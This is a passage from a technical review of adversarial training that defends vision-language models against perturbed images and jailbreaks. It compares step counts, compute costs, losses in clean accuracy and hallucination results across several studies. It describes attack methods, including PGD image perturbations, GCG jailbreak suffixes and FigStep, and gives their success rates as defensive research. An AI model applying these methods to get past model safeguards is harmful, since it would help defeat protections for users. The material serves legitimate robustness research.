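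The peak in accuracy at 8/255 may also be an error. The attack success rates in that row, 0.04 and 0.16, match those of the LLaVA in which only the projector was adversarially trained, but that model's accuracy was 53%. In the paper's main results, 57.7% is the accuracy of the fully trained model. The 8/255 row therefore seems to combine one model's attack results with another's accuracy. If the correct figure is 53%, accuracy would be almost the same at all three budgets, and 16/255 would look slightly better than 8/255 on these tests.

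Even if the 57.7% is right, the evidence for a peak is weak, because the gap of about five percentage points amounts to only three of LLaVA-Bench's 60 questions.

### Image steps and text steps in ProEAT

Lu and colleagues also trained Bunny for one epoch with different numbers of steps in ProEAT's image search (PGD) and text search (GCG). The text jailbreak rate in the table is the average over three kinds of attack.

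| PGD steps | GCG rounds | Text jailbreaks | FigStep | Related images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 55.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 51.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 54.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 48.6 |

Surprisingly, training Bunny on attacked images alone protected it against text jailbreaks, whereas training it on attacked text alone left it more vulnerable than before. The text attack ran GCG for only ten rounds, while attackers often run it for hundreds. If the resulting suffixes were too weak to make Bunny comply, it would have refused most of the training requests already, leaving the updates little to correct. A perturbed image can make the model comply much more easily, which gives the refusal loss more compliant responses to correct. Weak suffixes would explain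 why training on text attacks didn't protect Bunny, but not why the attack success rate rose.

The best number of PGD steps is harder to determine. The paper's text gives ten GCG rounds for the last run, but its table lists 50. If the text is right, the last two runs differ only in their PGD steps, and going from ten to 20 raised accuracy by six percentage points but also raised FigStep's success rate from 0% to 23%. If the table is right, the number of GCG rounds changed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the PGD steps.

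### One step, three or five

Malik and colleagues tested the number of steps more directly by tuning Align+AT with one, three and five PGD steps and attacking each model with APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. The row without steps shows Align, the same model with ordinary tuning.

| PGD steps in training | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| 1 | 42.1 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 43.5 | 30.2 |
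| 5 | 42.7 | 29.8 |

The paper labels these scores COCO and VQAv2, but they are almost certainly averages over the two captioning datasets and the four question-answering datasets, respectively. The full results for the three-step model give exactly those averages, while its scores on COCO and VQAv2 alone are 56.2 and 42.8.

Training with one attack step gave about 30% of the improvement that three steps gave. Five steps did no better than three, and the differences are small enough to be noise. Three steps is therefore a sensible default at 4/255. A budget of 8/255 might need more, but no experiment varies only the number of steps at that budget.

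The modest result for one step is better than the history of adversarial training would suggest. The usual single-step attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel value to the edge of the budget at once:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, p, y)$$

This finds the worst perturbation if the loss changes linearly within the budget. Training can break that assumption, because the model only has to lower its loss at the one point the attack reaches. In this invented example, the attacker moves the pixels along the gradient's direction by zero, two or four levels:

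| Loss after a move of | 0 levels | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| After training that makes the model robust | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| After training that only defeats the single step | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

An attack that jumps straight to four levels finds a loss of only 0.6 for the last model, which makes that model look even better than the robust one. PGD with smaller steps would find the loss of 3.0 halfway. Training loss falls in both cases, so the developer may not notice the difference without running a multi-step attack.

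The model may also learn to predict the correct answer from the pattern of pixel changes, which can reveal the answer because the single-step attack uses that answer to compute the perturbation.

Mądry and colleagues saw this failure in image classifiers in 2017. On CIFAR-10, their networks trained with the single-step attack classified more than 90% of single-step images correctly but practically none of the images perturbed by PGD. Researchers later named the sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting. The error of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier fell to 17.9% after adversarial training, but that test used only the single-step attack, so the figure is weak evidence of resistance to a longer search.

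Malik and colleagues tested their one-step model with a strong multi-step attack, which would have exposed such a collapse. Their set-up may have prevented it, because the perturbation budget in training was small, the encoder was already robust, and its weights were frozen, so training could not change how it responds to pixels. A single step may not be safe with a larger budget or an encoder that is also being trained.

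Lu and colleagues also tested ProEAT with the single-step attack in place of PGD. LLaVA's accuracy was 57.4% with one step and 57.7% with PGD, and the average attack success rate was 0.11 with one step and 0.07 with PGD. FigStep succeeded more often against the single-step version (0.27, compared with 0.07 for PGD), but images related to the request succeeded less often (0.08, compared with 0.27). These tests do not involve optimised pixels, so they would not reveal the kind of collapse Mądry and colleagues found.

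### R-Adapt: training budgets up to 16/255

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, varied the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 with a much lighter method, R-Adapt. It freezes all the pre-trained weights and adds two components near the start of the image encoder. One is a fixed filter that blurs the image slightly to remove the fine-grained noise that attacks often exploit. The other is an anchor, an array of numbers *A* that partly replaces the output *h* of the encoder's first attention layer:

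$$\hat{h} = 0.8A + 0.2h$$

Training changes only *A*, which contains about 590,000 numbers for the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5. They start as the layer's response to a plain white image, and training adjusts them over ten passes through 2,000 attacked ImageNet photographs. The loss measures whether CLIP matches each photograph to its category name, so R-Adapt does not train end to end. It also uses a prepared set of attacked images, whereas the methods above attack the current model again before each update.

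The design came from an experiment in which Nie and colleagues replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP one after another with those of FARE. Replacing the layer that turns pixels into patch vectors raised accuracy on attacked photographs of everyday objects from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the first attention layer raised it to 80.7%. Replacing deeper layers added little, and on photographs of flowers, which are further from FARE's training data, it lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images. This fits the earlier finding that extra training can make an encoder's robustness less general.

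To test LLaVA and the newer Qwen3-VL, they used *V-Attack* (2025), which changes what the model sees by manipulating "value" features, the content that an encoder's attention layers pass between patches. They ran the attack for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255 on 300 COCO images and asked three questions about each image. The table gives the percentage of responses under attack that were correct, meaning that they identified the original object.

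| Training budget | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.3 | 22.6 | 28.7 | 37.9 |
| 4/255 | 38.7 | 36.3 | 76.7 | 73.8 |
| 8/255 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| 16/255 | 85.3 | 79.4 | 75.3 | 72.4 |

LLaVA became much more robust as the training budget approached the attack budget. Qwen3-VL reached its full robustness at 4/255, and the small differences at larger budgets are within the sampling error. The best budget therefore depends on the model. Clean accuracy stayed above 98% throughout, but the test only required naming one object, so it would miss most of the loss of detail that CIDEr measures. The experiment also used a single attack budget, so it could not show a loss of performance under weaker attacks like the one Δ²LLaVA⁸ had.

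Nie and colleagues' classification results raise doubts about the strength of their attacks. FARE's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell only from 56.2% to 52.8% at 4/255. When Wang and colleagues attacked FARE with the same budget, its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 35.4% on ImageNet and from 76.3% to 27.2% on CIFAR-10, both among the 16 datasets. Such a small drop would make sense if the images had been optimised against ordinary CLIP and then used to test the defended models. In that case, the layer-replacement experiment would also overstate how much of FARE's robustness lies in its first layers, and R-Adapt could be much weaker against an attacker who accounts for the filter and the anchor.

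## What the training costs in compute

Most of the compute in adversarial tuning goes to the attack, because every PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the whole VLM. Pre-training a robust encoder takes far more compute than the tuning, but other developers can reuse the encoder.

### The cost of one update

For each batch, ordinary training makes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. PGD with *k* steps adds *k* passes of each kind. By this count, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses, training with PGD-3 takes four times as much compute as ordinary training, and PGD-5 takes six times as much.

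The count treats all backward passes as equal, but those in the attack are cheaper. When a model trains all its weights, each layer computes two gradients: one for its inputs, which the earlier layers need, and one for its own weights. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The attack holds the weights fixed, so it needs only the gradient for the inputs. If a forward pass costs 1, an ordinary update costs 3 and an attack step costs 2. The cost of adversarial training relative to ordinary training is then

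$$\frac{3 + 2k}{3}$$

which gives 3 for PGD-3 and about 4.3 for PGD-5.

LoRA changes the ratio because the frozen matrices need no weight gradients. An ordinary update then takes the compute of a little over 2 forward passes, and an attack step still takes 2. The ratio becomes about (2 + 2*k*)/2, or *k* + 1, so the textbook's figures apply to the LLaVA recipes. The table gives the approximate compute for one update, in forward passes, with the multiple of ordinary training in brackets.

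| Attack | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| PGD-1 | 5 (1.7×) | 4 (2×) |
| PGD-3 | 9 (3×) | 8 (4×) |
| PGD-5 | 13 (4.3×) | 12 (6×) |

These figures leave out differences between training losses. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that a training recipe for image classifiers with ten attack steps takes the compute of 27 forward passes, nine times as much as ordinary training. The attack steps account for 20 of the 27. Most of the rest comes from a loss that compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

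Running time also depends on the hardware and software. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that, in a small training job, one pass through the data takes about 13.4 seconds with three PGD steps and 110 seconds with 40. Each step therefore adds about 2.6 seconds to a base time of about 5.5 seconds, so training with three steps takes about 2.4 times as long as training with none.

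The steps for one image have to run one after another, because each starts from the perturbation the previous step produced. Extra GPUs let a developer attack more images at once, but the steps for each image still have to run in order.

### What LoRA saves

Wang and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the resources needed for tuning, and much of the saving is in memory. The Adam optimiser stores two running averages for each weight it trains. At four bytes per number, the averages for seven billion weights take about 56 GB, more than two of the team's 24 GB A5000 GPUs can hold. LoRA with a rank of 128 on all the large matrices in Vicuna's layers would train about 320 million weights, and their averages would take about 2.6 GB.

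The attack gets no such saving. If *v* stands for the visual tokens that the projector passes to the language model, the gradient at the pixels is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_v \mathcal{L}$$

Computing $\nabla_v \mathcal{L}$ requires a backward pass through the language model's layers, and carrying the gradient back to the pixels requires continuing through the projector and the encoder. A frozen layer still affects how a pixel change alters the answer, so the backward pass must include it.

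The software also has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. It can discard them after each attack step, so an attack with more steps takes more time but little extra memory.

### How long the training took

Wang and colleagues trained Δ²LLaVA⁸, the version with five attack steps, on four machines with eight A5000 GPUs each. The run took about a day and a half, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours. If the ratios for LoRA also hold here, PGD-3 would have taken about 770 GPU-hours on the same machines and ordinary tuning about 190.

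Training the ΔCLIP encoder took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips. The 512 is the number of TensorCores, and each chip has two, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v4* documentation. The pod therefore has 256 chips, and a week on it comes to about 43,000 chip-hours.

Robust pre-training took 37 times as many TPU v4 chip-hours as Δ²LLaVA⁸ took A5000 GPU-hours. The gap in compute is even larger because a TPU v4 chip is faster than an A5000, so robust pre-training took at least 97% of the two runs' combined compute.

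A rough estimate shows how the encoder's cost divides among its three training stages. The work for one image grows roughly in proportion to its number of patches, and the encoder trains all its weights, so the cost of a stage is about

$$\text{samples} \times \text{patches} \times (3 + 2k)$$

| Image width (pixels) | Patches | Samples | PGD steps | Share of samples | Estimated share of compute |
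|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 64 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 89% | 54% |
| 224 | 256 | 512 million | 3 | 9% | 28% |
| 336 | 576 | 128 million | 4 | 2% | 19% |

The estimate leaves out the text encoder and the captioning loss. On the same basis, training on every sample at full size with four attack steps, instead of starting with small images, would have taken about 8.5 times as much compute, or two months on the same pod.

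Wang and colleagues write that adversarial training often adds five to ten times more compute. By the formula above, their own pre-training took only about 2.7 times as much compute as the same schedule on clean images, because most samples had just two attack steps. ΔCLIP uses more compute than FARE mostly because it processes more images; FARE makes only two passes through ImageNet.

Training only the encoder does not always take less compute than tuning a whole VLM, even though the encoder is much smaller. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that training CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder on perturbed images took about six days on four A100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. An A100 is considerably faster than an A5000, so that run may have used more compute than Δ²LLaVA⁸'s tuning. Training the smaller ViT-B/16 encoder took ten hours on one A100. Writing captions for ImageNet with an eight-billion-parameter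 VLM took another 480 GPU-hours.

None of these methods adds attack steps when people use the finished model, whereas a defence that cleans each uploaded image or averages over many noisy copies adds computation to every request.

### Ways to spend less

Reusing a robust encoder saves the most compute. Malik and colleagues reused AdvXLCLIP-L, so they needed compute only to connect it to Vicuna and tune the combined model. A developer can build several VLMs on one such encoder, but has to repeat the adversarial tuning for each.

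They also attacked images only during instruction tuning, the second stage of training. LLaVA-1.5's standard recipe uses about 558,000 image-caption pairs in the first stage and 665,000 examples in the second, so attacking images in both stages would have nearly doubled the number of attacks. They did not think the small gain in question answering justified the extra compute.

Using fewer attack steps saves a predictable amount of compute. With LoRA, PGD-3 uses a third less compute than PGD-5, which was no more effective in tests. PGD-1 would use half as much compute as PGD-3 but gave only about 30% of its benefit.

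Freezing the encoder saves very little compute in adversarial training. In ordinary tuning, the backward pass can stop at the projector if the encoder is frozen. To compute an attack, it has to continue to the pixels, so freezing avoids only the encoder's weight gradients. These are a tiny part of the computation in each update, because CLIP's encoder has about 300 million weights and Vicuna has seven billion. The better reason to freeze a robust encoder is that further training can make it less robust.

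A developer can also make the perturbed images once, before tuning. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this to reduce hallucination, where a model names objects that are not in the image. They used PGD to find perturbations that made a VLM give the wrong answer about an object, then trained it on pairs of original and perturbed images. The method needed only 0.9% of the COCO dataset. The perturbations target the original model rather than the one being tuned, which is a drawback when the method is used as a defence.

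*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) describes another shortcut, which uses the same backward pass to compute the gradients for the weights and the pixel gradients the attack needs. To allow several changes to each image, the method trains on each batch *m* times in a row. It divides the number of epochs by *m* to keep the total number of updates constant.

Updating the weights *m* times on each batch suited image classifiers, which trained on the same photographs many times. LLaVA's instruction tuning goes through its data only once, so with *m* = 4 a developer would have to drop three quarters of the examples or make four times as many updates. The second option takes about as much compute as PGD-3 with LoRA, although it updates the weights four times per batch instead of once.

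The Householder method avoids gradients at the pixels, but it would save little time here. It took 12.7 seconds per pass through the data, compared with the estimated 13.4 for three-step PGD. It saves time mainly when it replaces longer attacks, and the LLaVA recipes already use short ones.

### The cost of ProEAT's searches

Lu and colleagues say that ProEAT focuses on the projector to keep the computation for adversarial training manageable. The projector is small, so updating it takes less memory, but the larger reduction comes from the loss. In the first stage, the loss only matches features, so neither the attack nor the update uses the language model. For LLaVA-1.5, a pass through the encoder and projector takes roughly 4% as much computation as a pass through the whole model. Ten attack steps therefore take less computation than one full forward pass.

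The saving ends with the joint stage, where the attack gradient has to pass through the language model, however small the projector is.

The text search can cost much more than the image search. Each GCG round needs one forward and one backward pass to shortlist replacement tokens, and then a forward pass for every candidate it tests. With *R* rounds and *B* candidates per round, the cost is about

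$$R\,(2 + B)$$

forward passes. If each of ProEAT's 20 rounds tested 64 candidates, the search would cost 1,320 forward passes per request, while ten PGD steps cost 20.

Attacking only 520 harmful requests limits ProEAT's total computation, but searching for one suffix per request would still take about 686,000 forward passes in this example. An ordinary training pass through LLaVA-Instruct-80K, including the updates, takes the equivalent of 160,000 to 240,000 forward passes. The real difference may be smaller because the visual tokens come before the suffix, so the software can reuse its calculations for them.

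On this estimate, the text search seems to add little protection for the compute it uses. Bunny gained most of its protection against text jailbreaks from training on attacked images alone, though that result comes from a single one-epoch run.

Lu and colleagues ran their experiments on one or more A800 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They conclude that ProEAT does not require substantially more compute than other defences. Their evidence is a chart whose bubble sizes show relative training time. It does not give hours, so it is of little help to a developer planning a run.

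### The size of the models tested

The main experiments all used small VLMs. Wang and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 models with a 7-billion-parameter language model, as did Malik and colleagues. Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, Bunny (4 billion parameters) and mPLUG-Owl2 (8.2 billion). SafeMed-R1, the medical system, had at most 8 billion parameters.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a related paper, includes adversarial fine-tuning of two VLMs with 13 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-13B. But its tests use misleading text and irrelevant images, so they do not show whether larger models gain robustness to pixel attacks.

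Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters when the data stay the same. A 70-billion-parameter VLM tuned like Δ²LLaVA⁸ would therefore need about 11,500 A5000 GPU-hours. Larger images would require even more compute, because they produce more visual tokens and every attack step processes all of them.

It is unclear how much robustness the extra compute would add. The nearest evidence comes from classifiers of tiny CIFAR-10 photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fits trends to 238 training runs of such classifiers. At one fixed amount of compute, a model a third the size of the previous best was slightly more robust, so a bigger network was not the best use of that compute. If these trends hold, current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness. This suggests that compute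 alone will not solve the problem, although the estimate is a very long extrapolation from a task much simpler than captioning.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their models could replace the standard CLIP and LLaVA in many applications. All three teams used research models, so their experiments do not show whether any company trains a deployed VLM on adversarially perturbed images.

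## Losses in captioning, question answering and reading text

Adversarial training requires extra compute and somewhat lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Part of the loss comes from replacing CLIP with a robust encoder and part from tuning the whole VLM on perturbed images. A developer can adopt the encoder without the tuning, so the two losses are worth measuring separately.

### The cost of the encoder and the cost of tuning

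Wang and colleagues tested four models on clean images. GQA has questions about objects and how they relate, and ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions. Captioning scores are CIDEr, MME perception scores are out of 2,000, and the rest are percentages.

| | Undefended LLaVA | Robust encoder, ordinary tuning | Tuned at 4/255 | Tuned at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 76.6 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 69.4 |
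| GQA | 62.0 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 57.1 |
| ScienceQA | 69.6 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| VizWiz | 54.1 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 53.8 |
| TextVQA | 46.1 | 45.1 | 44.5 | 38.9 |
| MME | 1511 | 1442 | 1399 | 1326 |
| COCO | – | 120.1 | 116.6 | 108.6 |
| Flickr30k | – | 80.0 | 78.0 | 66.0 |

The robust encoder lowered scores by less than two percentage points on every question-answering test, and tuning at 4/255 lowered them by at most two more. Tuning at 8/255 reduced scores much more, by 6.5 points on VQAv2, 6.2 on TextVQA and 14 CIDEr points on Flickr30k compared with ordinary tuning of the same encoder. Wang and colleagues describe their models as robust "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance", which is fair for the 4/255 version but not for the 8/255 one.

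The table omits captioning scores for the undefended model because its encoder in that test seems to have used smaller images. The model scored 121.7 on COCO, 78.8 on Flickr30k and 37.0% on TextVQA, where the 336-pixel version scored 46.1%.

The small loss attributed to the encoder is probably an underestimate. ΔCLIP has about twice as many weights as the CLIP encoder it replaced, and it learned from more images with richer captions. These advantages can hide losses from adversarial training. For example, ΔCLIP recognised 91.7% of car models in a standard test and CLIP 79.4%, a gain that more likely comes from the training data than from robustness. Wang and colleagues did not train a non-robust encoder of the same size on the same data, which a fair comparison would need.

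Malik and colleagues removed the difference in size, though not the difference in data, by using AdvXLCLIP-L as the robust encoder.

| Clean images | CLIP, ordinary tuning | Robust encoder, ordinary tuning (Align) | Robust encoder, adversarial tuning (Align+AT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 121.3 | 120.3 | 112.8 |
| Flickr30k | 79.4 | 71.9 | 64.8 |
| VQAv2 | 75.5 | 72.4 | 67.6 |
| OKVQA | 56.3 | 53.8 | 52.7 |
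| TextVQA | 42.9 | 39.0 | 36.3 |
| VizWiz | 43.6 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| Average, captions | 100.3 | 96.1 | 88.8 |
| Average, questions | 54.5 | 51.9 | 49.4 |

Both steps lowered scores here, the encoder by 4.2 points on captions and 2.7 on questions, and adversarial tuning by another 7.3 and 2.4. With the larger AdvXLCLIP-H, the ordinarily tuned model scored 122.7 on COCO and 42.3% on TextVQA, about the same as with CLIP. A bigger encoder can therefore make up for much of the loss, which supports the suspicion that ΔCLIP's size hides some of its own loss.

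The average of 88.8 for Align+AT's captions comes from the individual scores in Malik and colleagues' table, 112.79 on COCO and 64.82 on Flickr30k. Their text and table both give the average as 92.1, and they call the loss from tuning minimal on that basis. The table has a similar error for the model they attacked in both training stages, whose two scores average 87.3, not the 89.3 listed. Align+AT's averages under attack do match its individual scores. Either its clean average or one of its clean scores is wrong, so the loss from tuning is 7.3 points if the individual scores are right and 4.0 if the published average is.

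Adversarial tuning reduced performance on clean images more for Malik and colleagues than for Wang and colleagues at the same budget. One reason may be that Malik's group froze the encoder. When they trained it too, clean accuracy on VQAv2 was about 70%, compared with 67.6% when it was frozen, but the model was less robust to strong attacks.

Refusal training interferes less with ordinary performance, because the model still learns its ordinary answers from clean images. Lu and colleagues found that after ProEAT training, accuracy on LLaVA-Bench fell from 55.4% to 54.7% for Bunny and from 65.0% to 61.5% for mPLUG-Owl2. LLaVA's accuracy rose slightly, although a single stock refusal would have lowered it. Each change amounts to about two questions or fewer. Replacing the encoder with a FARE-style one lowered all three models' accuracy by 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points.

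### When the exchange is worthwhile

Whether these losses matter depends on how often the model meets an attack. Suppose an attacker perturbs a share *q* of the images it receives. If a defence lowers the clean score by *L* and raises the score under attack by *G*, it improves the average score when

$$q > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

For the robust encoder in Malik and colleagues' tests, this threshold is about 9% for both captions and questions, using the scores under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. For adversarial tuning it is much higher, even at the 4/255 budget used in training:

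| | Clean loss | Gain under attack at 4/255 | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, COCO | 3.5 | 4.3 | 45% |
| Wang and colleagues, VQAv2 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 16% |
| Malik and colleagues, COCO | 7.5 | 4.0 | 65% |
| Malik and colleagues, VQAv2 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 60% |

(The VQAv2 loss of 1.0 comes from the same test as the gain. The larger benchmark comparison above gives 1.8, which would raise the threshold to 25%.)

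Few deployed models would receive so many attacked images, so on average scores alone most developers should use the encoder without the tuning. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally bad. An error that an attacker chose, such as a false reading of a cheque or a road sign, could do far more harm than a slightly worse caption, and a developer worried about such errors might accept larger losses on unattacked images.

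### Which abilities suffer most

In both studies, the largest losses were in captioning Flickr30k photographs and reading text. Align+AT scored 18% lower than undefended LLaVA on Flickr30k and 15% lower on TextVQA, compared with 10% lower on VQAv2, 7% on COCO and 6% on OKVQA. Wang and colleagues' model scored 18% lower on Flickr30k and 14% lower on TextVQA when tuned adversarially at 8/255 than when tuned ordinarily, but less than 2% lower on ScienceQA, where a model can often find the answer without relying much on the picture. COCO scores may have fallen less than Flickr30k scores because LLaVA's instruction data includes many COCO photographs.

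Adversarial tuning at 4/255 had little effect on Δ²LLaVA's ability to read text in images. Its TextVQA accuracy fell from 45.1% to 44.5% in one test and rose from 42.7% to 43.3% in another.

On VizWiz, by contrast, tuning raised the score of Wang and colleagues' model. In their comparison, LLaVA with TeCoA or FARE also did better than undefended LLaVA on VizWiz, but worse on every other test. Many VizWiz questions can't be answered because the photograph is too blurred or badly aimed, and "unanswerable" then counts as correct. A model that picks up less detail may give that answer more often, so VizWiz is a poor measure of lost detail.

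Encoders trained on ImageNet lose the most ability to read text. LLaVA scored 31.0% on TextVQA with FARE and 24.3% with AdvXL-G, which also had extra ImageNet training. Malik and colleagues had retrained FARE at 336 pixels to rule out image size as the cause of the difference. Adding ordinary CLIP as a second encoder to the AdvXL-G model raised its score to 46.2%, so the language model could use text but the robust encoder was not supplying it. However, CLIP also brought back the vulnerability, and the combined model's accuracy fell to 9.0% under attack at 4/255.

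Nie and colleagues suggest how such detail gets lost. They compared the filters that FARE and CLIP first apply to an image, and found that FARE's respond more to broad shapes and less to fine patterns. For example, if a row of pixels alternates in brightness between 100 and 140, a filter that averages neighbouring pixels turns the whole row into 120 and erases the pattern, but a wide dark area next to a wide light one stays visible. Such filtering removes much of an attacker's fine noise, along with thin pen strokes.

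The next part of the encoder, its first attention block, changed even more. Nie and colleagues compared the block's output for a plain white image with its outputs for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 in CLIP and 0.95 in FARE, so FARE's first block barely responds to image content. Later blocks detect edges and textures instead. In the group's layer-replacement experiment, FARE's early layers also lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs.

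These measurements come from encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet and may not apply to robustly pre-trained ones, which kept much more of their ability to read text. Adversarial training also does not always impair recognition of fine texture. ΔCLIP's accuracy was far below CLIP's on satellite images (37.8% against 61.4%), but higher on a dataset made up entirely of textures (60.0% against 55.7%).

### Object hallucination

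A model that captures less detail from an image might report objects that are absent but usually appear in similar scenes. POPE tests for this with yes/no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present, and the other half name one that is absent. The absent objects are chosen at random in one version of the test, from common objects in another, and from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture in the hardest version.

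The score is F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall *R* (the share of present objects that the model confirms):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives a score of 66.7%, so only scores above that are useful.

| Average F1 (%) | Wang and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
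| Undefended LLaVA | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| FARE encoder | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Robustly pre-trained encoder, ordinary tuning | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| Adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 83.0 | – |

Adversarial tuning at 4/255 lowered the score by 0.6 points in one study and raised it by 1.4 in the other. Malik and colleagues conclude that robustness training makes the model better at recognizing what is in the image, but their tuned model still scored below undefended LLaVA. Each version of POPE has only 3,000 questions, and each team trained one model per setting, so differences of about a point could easily be due to chance. The results do rule out a large increase in this kind of hallucination. In Wang and colleagues' models, most of the decline at 4/255 came from the hardest version, where F1 fell from 83.2% to 81.7%.

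FARE did much worse, scoring only about half as far above 66.7% as the undefended model. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the LLaVA models with TeCoA and FARE report a bench that is not there in an image of a girl riding a scooter. In another, the same two models miss a pair of red traffic lights. Wang and colleagues attribute this miss to the encoders' smaller 224-pixel images. But image size cannot be the main reason for FARE's low score, because Malik and colleagues' 336-pixel version did no better.

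Each POPE question is about one named object, so a model could do well on POPE and still invent objects, colours or actions in a long description. Neither team measured such errors.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple classification problem in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals *y* 95% of the time and −*y* otherwise. The other *d* features are faint, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1.

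If *d* = 900 and η = 0.1, the sign of a single faint feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1*y* and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033. The mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary classifier will rely on the average.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can shift each faint feature by 0.2 towards the wrong label. This moves its mean from 0.1*y* to −0.1*y*, so the average now indicates the wrong label. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8, so it keeps its sign.

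| The classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the faint features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Adversarial training leads to the second classifier, which is almost five percentage points less accurate on clean inputs because it does not use the features that an attacker can reverse.

A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the problem. Consider the 5% of clean examples whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of all examples, so it can get at most a fifth of this group wrong. On the rest, it has to trust the faint features over the strong one. But when an attacker reverses the faint features of an example whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like a clean member of that group with the opposite label. The classifier then gives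 the wrong answer at least four times in five. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, for a strong feature that is right with probability *p* and a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ,

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that settles for 96% clean accuracy could keep up to 76% under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the digit, while the adversarially trained one did not. Training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, without any attacks. Adding more weakly related pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

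People read signs and recognise dogs accurately, and perturbations of 4/255 do not fool them, which suggests that a model could also be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, today's models may depend on brittle features and lose accuracy without them.

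The objection is partly valid for reading text, though. A budget of 4/255 can erase faint lettering, but black print differs from white paper by around 200 levels, so a perturbation that small cannot hide it. The toy problem explains why a robust model must give up the faintest details, but not why LLaVA with FARE gets so many more TextVQA questions wrong.

### Whether more data narrows the gap

Part of the loss may come from too little data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) shows that adding perturbed examples can make a model worse on clean data even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists and every label is correct. With limited data, the simplest model that fits the perturbed examples may be wrong on other inputs. In linear regression, extra unlabelled data can remove this loss completely, but the paper leaves open whether it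 can do so in general.

The practical version is called robust self-training. An ordinary model labels a large set of extra images, and a new model then trains adversarially on these and the original ones. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives results for CIFAR-10:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
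| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The extra images closed about 30% of the clean accuracy gap and also improved robustness. Some of the gain may come from a different training loss, since robust self-training used a modified form of adversarial training.

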